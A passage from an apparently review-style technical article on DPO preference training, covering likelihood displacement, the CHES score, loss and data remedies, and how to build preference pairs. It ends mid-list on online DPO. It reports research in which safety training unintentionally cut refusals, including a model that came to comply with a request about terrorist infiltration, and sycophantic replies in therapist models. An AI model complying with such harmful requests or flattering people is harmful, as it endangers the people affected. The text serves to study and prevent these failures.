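DPO moves h in the direction u⁺ − u⁻, the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. Any other token gains from this move if its own vector points the same way. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions, with "No" at (−2, 1), "Never" at (−3, 0) and "Yes" at (2, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Moving h by that amount has these effects:

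| Token | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −1 | 85% | 13% |
| Never | −3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Yes | +3 | 10% | 86% |

"No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the preference label specifies. But "Never" is more negative than "No" in this example, so moving the model away from "Never" also moves it towards "Yes".

Training changes the tokens' vectors too, and this helps the preferred token. For a single pair of one-token responses, Razin and colleagues show that the preferred token's log-probability grows in proportion to:

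(1 − p⁺ + p⁻) · ‖h‖² + (u⁺ − ū) · (u⁺ − u⁻)

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the two tokens' probabilities, and ū is the average of all tokens' vectors, weighted by their probabilities. The first term comes from changing the tokens' vectors and is never negative. The second comes from changing h and can be negative, as in the example. If h stayed fixed, displacement could not happen in this setting.

### The CHES score for longer responses

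Longer responses have a hidden embedding for every token, and similarity between these embeddings adds to the effect. Razin and colleagues turned this part of their analysis into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and call the sum H⁺. Do the same for the rejected response to get H⁻. Then:

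CHES = H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The CHES score is the similarity of the two responses minus the preferred response's similarity to itself. It has the same form as the gradient condition, with embeddings in place of gradients, and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability. The score takes much less computation than the gradients because it needs only one forward pass over the data. In the full formula, each inner product between two embeddings has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. CHES simplifies this by setting every coefficient to one, which the researchers justify by noting that on average over 69% of the coefficients were positive.

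To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, the dataset of rated responses described earlier, by CHES score and took five subsets of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. They trained a separate model with DPO on each subset. The preferred responses' log-probabilities rose in the lowest-scoring subsets and fell further as the scores increased. This pattern held for all the models tested, and a second dataset gave similar results.

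Two other measures failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, adjusted for length. The other was the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings. In almost every subset chosen by these measures, the preferred responses became more probable, and the few drops were small.

CHES may succeed partly because it is sensitive to length. Hidden embeddings of different responses nearly always have positive inner products (over 99% of them for Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback), so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms. If every embedding were the same vector of length one, a preferred response of 50 tokens and a rejected one of 100 would score 5,000 − 2,500 = 2,500. Swapping the labels would give 5,000 − 10,000 = −5,000. A length-normalised version of CHES replaces both sums with averages and gives zero in both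 cases. The main comparison did not include length as an alternative measure, so it is hard to say how much of CHES's predictive success came from similarity.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues tried to make two models refuse more unsafe requests. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. They trained each model with DPO on 85% of its pairs.

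| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and the rates for held-out prompts dropped similarly. The training was meant to encourage only refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the drop.

Both models already refused most of the prompts, so over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, much like "No" against "Never". Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered that of the other, and compliant answers became more likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from this experiment in which Gemma at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after training.

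Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have higher length-normalised CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of same-type pair alone also lowered the refusal rate. Breaking the ties at random instead of with the reward model made little difference, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not cause the drop.

### How the explanations compare

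In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and colleagues attributed displacement to pairs of responses with a small edit distance. Razin and colleagues agree that similar responses are the problem but disagree about how to measure similarity, since edit distance did not predict displacement on ordinary preference data. Edit distance also cannot explain the results of the one-word experiments. "No" is one token away from both "Never" and "Yes", yet the probability moves to words with the same meaning in one case and the opposite meaning in the other.

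The contradiction is narrower than it may seem, because Pal and colleagues demonstrated their effect in controlled settings, with pairs that differed very little. Yuan and colleagues also show, in simplified models, that the inner product of the gradients grows as the responses share more tokens. Edit distance may therefore work for two solutions to a sum that differ in one digit, but not for two independently written answers about holiday destinations.

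Gradient entanglement and CHES are compatible. Razin and colleagues start from the same inner product of gradients and break it down into token vectors and hidden embeddings. Entanglement gives the exact first-order condition for one pair, and CHES approximates part of that condition with little compute.

Another explanation is that the rejected response dominates the loss. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, describe three stages: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability spreads to unseen responses. They argue that, ignoring sign, the loss is π(y⁺|x)/π(y⁻|x) times as sensitive to the rejected response's probability as to the preferred one's. If the preferred response has a probability of 40% and the rejected one 10%, this ratio is 4. If the rejected one drops to 0.1% while the preferred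 one stays at 40%, it is 400.

Researchers illustrated this with a small network that had four prompts and ten possible responses. Each of the eight responses in the preference data started with a probability of 12%. At first, training made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, as intended. Later the preferred responses also became less likely, and the two responses absent from the data became more likely.

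The experiment shows that displacement can appear late in training, but the explanation is incomplete. Training changes probabilities only indirectly, by updating parameters. In the DPO gradient, the two log-probabilities have the same weight, βw, throughout. That weight shrinks as the rejected response becomes less likely, so the push on that response doesn't grow without limit. The imbalance must come from the lengths of the gradients instead. The gradient of a token's log-probability is close to zero when the model is nearly certain of the token, but stays large when the token is improbable. The preferred response's probability therefore falls most easily when that response is probable and the rejected one is improbable.

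*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) points out that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the loss approaches its minimum whatever the preferred response's probability is, as long as that stays above zero. The loss therefore allows the preferred response to become less likely, though training won't necessarily make this happen.

In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace that freedom to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. For each response it covers, the penalty is proportional to t log t, where t is the response's probability divided by its original probability. This expression is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37. When the data contain only two responses to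 a prompt, some other response probably has at least as high a reward as either. The best policy under the flawed objective then cuts both responses in the data to about 37% of their original probability or less, because the other response can gain probability without any penalty.

The explanations also differ on where the lost probability goes. Yan and colleagues expect it to scatter at random. Ren and Sutherland argued in 2024 that lowering the probability of an already improbable response mainly raises the probability of whatever was already most probable, which they call the squeezing effect. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats squeezing as a separate problem from the joint decline of both responses. Razin and colleagues prove that squeezing alone cannot cause displacement in the setting Ren and Sutherland analysed, because training's upward effect on the preferred response always offsets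 it. In their own account, where the probability goes depends on the embeddings, and they consider it hard to predict which long responses will gain.

Larger datasets can make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues show that, for one-token responses, training on one prompt usually also raises the probability of that prompt's preferred token on other prompts. A preferred token can therefore lose probability to the preferred tokens of unrelated examples, even if no labels contradict each other.

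### When displacement is harmless

A drop in the preferred response's log-probability isn't necessarily a problem. In many datasets the preferred response is only the better of two mediocre ones, and a good model should write something better than either. Because DPO succeeds at general instruction following, Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless there.

A drop in the probability of one exact long response matters little, because the model will almost never write that response. The drop does harm only if the same parameter change makes similar good responses less likely.

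Pipano and colleagues provide a direct example. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO to summarise forum posts. After one pass through the data, many preferred summaries had become less probable, yet a judge still preferred the model's new summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time. The trouble came with more training:

| Passes through the data | Win rate of DPO over the original model |
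|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 34.7% |

Of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three passes. A moderate fall can therefore be the start of a process that later becomes harmful, although the experiment does not prove that displacement caused the drop in win rate.

Displacement is more dangerous when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics almost every alternative to a correct solution is wrong, which may be why several groups have found that DPO lowers scores on reasoning benchmarks. Displacement is also more dangerous when the model should learn to write the preferred responses, such as answers from a stronger model.

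In safety training, the effect of lowering the preferred response's probability depends on which responses become more likely instead. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found a pronounced fall in the preferred responses' probability when they applied DPO to Gemma 2. Yet across eight model families, DPO gave some of the best protection against harmful requests, though it also led to more refusals of harmless requests and worse answers. They started with models that had only had basic instruction tuning and trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF. Razin and colleagues instead trained models that already refused most prompts, mostly on pairs of refusals, where lowering the probability of both responses moves the model away from refusing.

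### Adding weight to the preferred response

The most direct remedy is to add a supervised loss, which rewards the model for giving the preferred response a high probability:

loss = DPO loss − α log π(y⁺|x)

This raises the weight on the preferred response's gradient from βw to βw + α. DPO-Positive, the method that Pal and colleagues proposed, adds weight only when it is needed. It subtracts a penalty from the margin once the preferred response has become less probable than it was under the reference model:

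DPO-Positive loss = −log σ( margin − λ · max(0, −r⁺) ), where r⁺ is the preferred response's implicit reward

Suppose β = 0.1 and λ = 5, and the preferred response has lost 5 nats and the rejected one 15. The margin is 1, which gives a DPO loss of 0.313. But r⁺ is −0.5, so the penalty is 2.5 and the DPO-Positive loss is 1.70. The rejected response would have to lose more than 30 nats for the DPO-Positive loss to fall below its starting value.

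A third approach reduces the weight on the rejected response. Cho and colleagues' Bounded-DPO replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of λ times the policy's probability and 1 − λ times the reference model's. The mixture cannot fall below (1 − λ) times the original probability, so making the rejected response even less likely soon does little to reduce the loss. For a single pair, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, provided the loss never rises during training. At λ = 0.5, a preferred response that starts at 40% therefore cannot drop below 20%.

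The table shows the changes these losses produce for the pair with squared gradient lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, again in units of ηβw. Here β = 0.1 and, for the supervised loss, w = 0.5.

| Loss | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| DPO + supervised loss, α = 0.02 | +0.6 | −2 | +2.6 |
| DPO + supervised loss, α = 1 | +79 | +96 | −17 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5, with the penalty active | +19 | +21 | −2 |
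| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5, first step | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

All the remedies make the preferred response more likely, but too much extra weight on it shrinks the gap between the two responses. When the inner product exceeds ‖g⁺‖², the condition that causes displacement, imitating the preferred response raises the rejected response's log-probability even faster than the preferred one's. For this pair, only values of α between about 0.0125 and 0.04 make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

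Cho and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the supervised loss. In their plots of the loss for a single pair, α = 0.01 and α = 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, α = 1 worked well, and α = 10 moved the policy far from the reference model. They note that at β = 0.1 and α = 1 the supervised term pushes on the preferred response at least ten times as hard as DPO does, and that its share grows as w shrinks. Training then mostly imitates the preferred responses, which helps only if they are worth imitating. They object that DPO-Positive's loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero.

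Yan and colleagues propose adjusting the weights on the two gradients during training or adding a supervised loss. They describe a trade-off between preventing displacement and keeping the benefits of preference learning over imitation.

Yuan and colleagues suggest dividing each gradient by its own length. The two gradients are then equally long, so the log-probability of the preferred response cannot fall to first order. For the pair in the table, it would rise by 0.33 and that of the rejected response would fall by 0.5, in units that differ from the table's. They also suggest training only on selected tokens, because the overall gradients of two responses can be strongly aligned even when the gradients at individual tokens are not.

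### Changing the penalty

Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest when the response keeps its original probability (t = 1). In the resulting loss, SquaredPO, each implicit reward is β(log t)/t. If the preferred response's probability halves, its implicit reward falls twice as much as under DPO.

In the summarisation experiment, SquaredPO's win rate over the original model stayed between 50.6% and 51.0% for all four passes. The preferred responses still lost probability, but much less than with DPO, and only 4.21% of those whose probability fell in the first pass kept losing it in every later pass. After one pass, DPO and SquaredPO scored nearly the same on general benchmarks (7.925 and 7.924 on MT-Bench).

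A win rate of 51% also means that SquaredPO hardly improved on the original model. One reason may be that it soon stops training on a pair. At the team's β of 0.01, a 6-nat drop in the rejected response's log-probability adds 0.06 to the margin under DPO but 24 under SquaredPO, which makes the weight w practically zero. The experiment therefore shows that SquaredPO avoids damage over long runs, but not that it learns more from the preferences. The team had chosen its settings for DPO, so tuning them for SquaredPO might improve the result.

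Cherednichenko and Klypa's method, Suan, instead penalises each response separately when its probability rises or falls from its original value. This penalty pulls a preferred response that has lost probability back up, whatever has happened to the rejected one. The pull is capped, so it cannot overwhelm the preference signal. The preference part of the loss does not use the reference model and gives more weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

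In the researchers' tests, Suan largely prevented preferred responses from becoming less likely. It came close to DPO on safety while refusing fewer harmless requests and giving better answers. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings but ran DPO and the other baselines with published defaults. They did vary β for DPO on Llama 3.1, and Suan still gave better answers and refused fewer harmless requests at every value they tried.

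Displacement also affects models that process images, and *ACPO* (2026) proposes asymmetric constraints on the two responses to counter it there.

### Removing the pairs that cause it

Another option is to change the data rather than the loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Training on the full dataset with an added supervised loss also prevented the drop, but filtering increased refusals more. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

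A separate set of pairs, with responses from many models and labels from human raters, caused no displacement even without filtering. Yan and colleagues expect less displacement when the pairs come from the model being trained, but the pairs that lowered the refusal rates did come from that model. If a model nearly always refuses, two samples from it will usually both be refusals.

Discarding 95% of the data is a drawback, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether filtering by CHES helps with general instruction following. Chen and colleagues object that the discarded pairs may still contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, trains on clearly separated pairs in the usual way. For the others, it makes small random changes to the model's output layer instead of following the gradient of a preference loss, and checks whether each change raises the preferred response's probability and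 lowers the rejected one's. It combines the results into a direction for the update. This targets displacement directly, since a change that lowers both probabilities does not count as an improvement.

In the reported experiments, ComPO outperforms existing direct methods on models from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. However, it selects difficult pairs by how close the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses are. Two responses can have similar log-probabilities without having similar embeddings or gradients, so ComPO may set aside some pairs that ordinary DPO could learn from safely.

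## How different should the two responses in a pair be?

Researchers disagree about how different the two responses in a pair should be. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one school of thought that pairs a strong response with a much weaker one, and another that prefers pairs with minimal differences. Pairs of very similar responses can cause displacement, which seems to favour larger differences.

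A wide gap between the two responses makes the label more reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a single verdict favours the worse response 45% of the time if the rewards differ by 0.2, but only 5% of the time if they differ by 3.

The argument for minimal differences is that DPO can learn from anything that distinguishes the two responses. If the preferred response is correct but also longer and full of bullet points, the model can lower the loss just as well by learning to write bullet points as by learning to be correct. It can't lower the loss by learning length or formatting if the responses differ only in correctness.

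The two schools conflict less than they seem to, because how much two responses differ in quality is separate from how much they differ in wording. An answer with the wrong dose of a medicine may differ from the right one by a single digit and still be far worse.

### What perfect training would learn

Suppose the preferred responses come from one source and the rejected ones independently from another. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that perfect DPO training then leads to this policy:

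π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( π⁺(y|x) / π⁻(y|x) )^(1/β)

Here π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities that the preferred and rejected sources generate response y. If the sources are identical, the ratio is one for every response and the policy stays at the reference model, so there is almost nothing to learn from sources that are nearly identical.

Suppose 20% of the preferred responses contain a worked example, compared with 10% of the rejected ones and 10% of the reference model's, and the sources differ in no other way. At β = 1, perfect training raises the model's rate to 20%, matching the preferred responses. At β = 0.1, it raises the rate to 99.7%. Pan and colleagues use the β = 1 case to argue that a model is unlikely to become much better than its preferred responses. Under the same formula, however, the β values developers often use can move the model far beyond its preferred responses, making it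 either better or worse than they are.

Won and colleagues derive an equivalent relation and solve it for the rejected source, assuming that the preferred responses come from the reference model:

π⁻(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · ( π₀(y|x) / π\*(y|x) )^β

If the ideal policy π\* writes some response ten times as often as the reference model, then at β = 0.1 the rejected source should write it about 0.79 times as often as the chosen source, before normalisation. In theory, a slight difference between the sources is therefore enough. But this result assumes that the pairs cover every possible response, and a small dataset may not reveal such a slight difference. Calculating the ratio also requires knowing the ideal policy, so developers cannot use the result directly.

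### How much the preferred response matters

Pan and colleagues tested the effect of each response's quality on Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. They collected five responses to each prompt and ranked them with a reward model. These are the length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 12.7% before DPO:

| Preferred | Rejected | UltraFeedback (41,633 prompts) | Open Assistant 2 (4,603 prompts) |
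|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 17.0% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, changing the rejected response moved the win rate by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred one moved it by up to 10.7. A worse preferred response also narrows the reward gap between the two, so the team built further datasets to separate the effect of the preferred response's quality from that of the gap. Better preferred responses raised the win rate from 24.3% to 33.0% when the gap was held at about 3.5 reward units. Widening the gap from 1.34 to 4.51 units while keeping the preferred responses identical raised it only from 28.4% to 29.2%.

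The gap could still matter, since even the smallest average gap, 1.34, would correspond to a 79% preference if the reward model's scores were on the Bradley-Terry scale. The large effect of the preferred response appeared mainly on AlpacaEval. On school mathematics, replacing low-quality preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the best ones raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.4%.

### When the rejected response is too bad

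The rejected response matters more when the difference between the two responses is extreme. A common way to build pairs is to sample several responses from the model, score them with a reward model, and pair the best with the worst. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that drawing more samples could worsen the results. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

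To find out why, they picked seven responses per prompt: the best, the worst, and the five with rewards closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings. The results below are from a follow-up on Llama 3 8B Instruct with 400 samples per prompt.

| Rejected response | Win rate with the best response preferred | Win rate with a response two standard deviations above the mean preferred |
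|---|---|---|
| Worst | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| One below | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| One above | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Two above | 28.4% | Not applicable |

With the best response preferred, Xiao and colleagues' table shows nearly the same result whenever the rejected response scored between two standard deviations below the mean and the mean itself, although they stress the lower end of that range. The win rate dropped sharply only when the rejected response was the worst of all or almost as good as the preferred one.

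They attribute the poor results from pairs with the worst response to overfitting, since those pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best win rate. Their mathematical argument, that a large gap in the reward model's scores saturates the loss, is less convincing because those scores do not appear in the DPO loss. A more likely reason is that the worst of 400 responses is so unusual that the model can learn to avoid it without learning much about ordinary mistakes.

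The proposed method uses the best of all samples as the preferred response and the worst of only five as the rejected one. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well within the plateau. Win rates with this method generally rose as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, although the win rate for Llama 3 8B Instruct fell slightly between 100 and 200.

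### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that a model can gain a lot from preferred responses worse than its own, as long as the rejected responses are worse still. This suggests that the quality of the preferred response doesn't set a ceiling on how much the model can improve.

In their simplest experiment, the aim was to make Llama 3.2 3B use more bold section headings. It wrote 5.9 per response before training.

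| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with 3 headings | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning trained the model towards using three headings, while DPO trained it to prefer more, and the model ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The formula predicts this kind of overshoot when β is low.

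Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to a full training run. The developers of Tülu 3 had built its preference data from 271,000 prompts, using strong models to write the responses and GPT-4o to score them. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues used a simpler method, pairing a response from Qwen 2.5 3B with one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B and always marking the 3B response as preferred. Training on these pairs raised the 8B model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the preferred responses, scored only 57.5.

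They also offer a proof for a simple classifier represented by a vector. The closer its direction is to that of the correct vector, the more accurate the classifier is. Suppose the better of two teachers has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the correct vector and the worse one 0.1. Subtracting the worse teacher's vector from the better one's leaves a component of 0.2 in the correct direction, which can help even a student whose similarity starts at 0.8. The teachers' errors add noise, but when the vectors have many dimensions, this noise is mostly unrelated to the student's errors. Training has to stop before the student picks up too much of the noise.

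Researchers tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models as sources of the two responses. Scores rose with the quality gap between the responses until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Only two pairings made the model being trained worse. Both used the 72B model's responses as the preferred ones, and the rejected ones came from either the 32B or the 14B model. In these runs, the log-probabilities of both responses fell during training. The researchers suspect that this did harm because even the rejected responses were much better than the trained model's own.

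Geng et al. and Pan et al. started from the same Tülu 3 checkpoint but reached different conclusions about the preferred response. One reason may be the benchmarks they used. The Qwen experiments averaged 11 benchmarks, many of them tests of knowledge, mathematics or code, while the largest effects in the other study were on a chat benchmark. In both studies, preferred responses much worse than the model's own reduced the gain.

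### When one model always wins

Always preferring the larger model's response saves the cost of a judge, but it means that anything characteristic of that model predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well a single feature can do this. If the larger model's responses have the feature with probability p⁺ and the smaller model's with probability p⁻, the feature alone identifies the preferred response with accuracy:

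½ + ½ · |p⁺ − p⁻|

If one model uses bold text in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bold text identifies the preferred response 75% of the time. More pairs from the same two models don't reduce this bias. With many models, each sometimes preferred and sometimes rejected, the differences can cancel out.

To test this, they took the OLMo 2 1B preference dataset, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from a larger and a smaller model. They tried five such pairings, and a version with nine models in three tiers of ability, in which the higher tier's response was always labelled as preferred. The table shows the change in average score on seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

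| Model trained | Many models, with a judge | One pairing (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

OLMo 2 1B itself gained 4.80 points on four benchmarks from the original data, but lost 0.14 on average with a single pairing.

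The single-pairing data did contain shortcuts. Qwen3 4B's response was longer than Qwen3 0.6B's in 82% of pairs, whereas the preferred response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. The OLMo 2 pairings had almost no difference in length, but in one of them a simple classifier could still tell preferred from rejected answers to mathematical questions fairly well from formatting alone. In another pairing, it did so perfectly. The trained models also reached much higher implicit-reward accuracy on single-pairing data without a matching gain on benchmarks.

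Using nine models closed at most about two fifths of the gap to the original data, so the judge's verdicts on individual pairs probably matter too. Curci and colleagues did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, so the evidence that these differences caused the poor results is indirect. They also did not test the Qwen 2.5 pairing that worked well for Geng and colleagues. That pairing matched GPT-4o's verdict 80.5% of the time, and a less reliable one may well do worse.

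### The distance-calibrated reward margin

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine the aims of both schools in one number. Their distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) divides the gap in quality by the total difference between the responses:

DCRM = ( σ(reward gap) − 0.5 ) / ( edit distance + log-probability distance + 1 )

The reward gap comes from a separate reward model. The edit distance is counted in tokens, and the log-probability distance is the absolute difference, in nats, between the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses. The average reward gaps in the datasets studied were between 0.01 and 0.04, so the scores are tiny and the example below multiplies them by 1,000.

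| Pair | Reward gap | Edit distance | Log-probability distance | DCRM × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separately written answers | 0.04 | 399 | 100 | 0.020 |
| The same, but equally probable | 0.04 | 399 | 0 | 0.025 |
| An answer and a small correction | 0.01 | 9 | 0 | 0.25 |

The small correction scores ten times as high as the equally probable answers, although its reward gap is only a quarter as large.

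DCRM gives a pair a higher score when the two responses have similar log-probabilities, whereas ComPO treats such pairs as difficult and sets them aside. DCRM fits better with how DPO works, since near-ties in log-probability hardly hinder training. But its formula has no term for similar gradients, so it can give its highest scores to near-identical responses that DPO separates slowly or that cause displacement. The formula also adds a quantity measured in tokens to one measured in nats, with no principled reason for weighting them equally.

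Across datasets built in different ways, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The reward gap alone correlated at 0.43, and the two distances at −0.51 and −0.55. The datasets also differed in where their responses came from, which may explain part of the correlation.

Always choosing the same model's response as the winner can make the trained model worse. Huang and Goyal trained Llama 3.2 1B on pairs with one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B. When they used a reward model to pick each winner, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 14.2% to 20.0%. When they always labelled Gemma's response the winner, it fell from 14.2% to 10.3%. These fixed labels contradicted the reward model in the roughly 30% of pairs where it scored Mistral's response higher. They also made style a predictor of the winner. Gemma used more emojis, for example, and the trained model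 picked up such habits.

Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to choose new pairs from existing responses. For Llama 3.2 1B, this raised the win rate from 22.8% to 24.8% with the model's own responses and from 19.4% to 21.7% with Mistral's. For Llama 2 7B with its own responses, it made almost no difference (22.4% both times). Llama 2's win rate was 22.1% without the log-probability term, 24.0% without the edit distance and 14.8% without the reward gap. The reward gap is therefore the essential part of DCRM, and the evidence for the two distances is weaker.

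### Pairs that the judge rates equal

Two responses that a judge rates about equally may still have quite different log-probabilities. *DPL* (Nath, Volozin and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 gave both responses the same rating in about 17% of UltraFeedback pairs. If one response in such a pair is still labelled as preferred, DPO widens the margin as it would for any other pair, although the ideal margin for a true tie is zero.

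Some of the methods described earlier use the ratings to handle ties. Reward-model distillation sets a target margin of zero when the scores are equal. ML-RDPO does nearly the same when it is set to rely heavily on the ratings. With V = 0.01, for example, the margin settles at 0.005.

Nath and colleagues instead use tied pairs to teach the model which responses are good or bad in themselves. Their method, DPL, has no reference model. Its loss has three parts: one trains the model to imitate the preferred response, one compares the two responses, and one makes the rejected response less probable. The weights of these parts depend on GPT-4's ratings of the responses from 1 to 10. If tied responses score at least 7, the model only learns to imitate one of them. If they score below 4, it only learns to avoid one. If they score in between, the imitation is weaker.

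The researchers trained Phi-3 Mini, a small model from Microsoft, with and without the tied pairs. Leaving them out lowered win rates against other methods by about two points for one version of DPL and four for another. This suggests that tied pairs contain useful examples even though they don't show which response is better. The comparison did not include DPO, so it is unclear whether developers who use DPO should drop such pairs.

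### Pairs that differ in a few decisive words

Minimal differences are most attractive when a short phrase determines whether a response is acceptable. In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese-language models that play the therapist in dialogues with autistic children. When a child answers wrongly or changes the subject, the therapist should stay neutral and repeat or simplify the instruction. The models often agreed with the child instead, a fault known as sycophancy.

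To build each pair, the team had a language model invent a wrong or evasive answer from the child, and a therapist model replied. If the reply was sycophantic, it became the rejected response, and GPT-4.1 corrected it with as few changes as possible to produce the preferred one. If the reply was good, GPT-4.1 wrote a faulty version of it. After an expert removed unsuitable pairs, 912 remained for training and 182 for testing. The responses averaged only about 13 to 17 characters. Even with minimal editing, the two responses in a training pair were only 37% similar on average, because correcting an evasive exchange often meant replacing much of the reply.

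The method, TD-DPO, changes the weights of the tokens in the rejected response. Tokens that differ from the preferred response count double, and shared tokens count half. The preferred response keeps its normal weights. Human-judged results were as follows:

| Model | Replies without sycophancy, before preference training | After DPO | After TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Chinese 8B | 60.4% | 79.7% | 89.0% |
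| Yi 1.5 9B | 64.8% | 81.3% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.1% | 87.9% | 92.9% |

DPO also made Qwen's replies longer and more repetitive. Their average length grew from 9.5 to 17.8 tokens, while TD-DPO's replies averaged 7.8 tokens. Lai and colleagues found that DPO had made the model less likely to stop at the right point and had changed the probabilities of shared tokens more than TD-DPO did.

Part of TD-DPO's benefit may come from imitation. In ordinary DPO, the preferred response raises the probability of a shared opening and the rejected response lowers it, and the two effects cancel exactly. In TD-DPO, the preferred response still pushes at full strength but the rejected one pushes at half strength, so the opening becomes more probable. This resembles the supervised loss that other researchers add to prevent displacement. Results were best with a weight of one half on shared tokens and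 got worse as that weight approached zero.

Without the instruction to make minimal edits, the share of replies that GPT-4.1 judged free of sycophancy fell from 86.8% to 84.1% for DPO and from 92.3% to 87.9% for TD-DPO. On 182 test cases, that is a drop of only five and eight replies. The evidence for minimal edits is encouraging but limited, and it comes from very short replies in one field.

### What this means for building pairs

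For general instruction following, it is safest to pair the best available response, as the preferred one, with a clearly worse but ordinary response. Widening the gap further brings little benefit, and using the very worst of hundreds of samples as the rejected response can do harm. If strong responses are unavailable, two weaker ones can still help, provided the preferred one is not far below the model's own level.

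Judging each pair individually is safer than always favouring the same model's response. Before training, a simple classifier can quickly test how well length and formatting alone predict the label. If it identifies most of the preferred responses, the language model can learn the same shortcut.

Minimal edits suit narrow faults that a few words can correct. Because the two responses then overlap so much, the preferred response's log-probability is worth tracking during training. If it falls or the writing deteriorates, the tokens are worth weighting. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the best gap between responses may differ for larger models.

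## Do fresh samples or a different loss cure these failures?

Stored pairs represent the model's outputs less accurately as training changes the model, however carefully a developer chose them. Online DPO avoids this problem by having the model generate new pairs during training. Many other methods keep the stored pairs and change the loss instead. Each approach helps with some of the failures, but neither cures them all.

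### How online DPO works

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, use a typical version, which repeats five steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts.
2. Have the current policy write several responses to each prompt.
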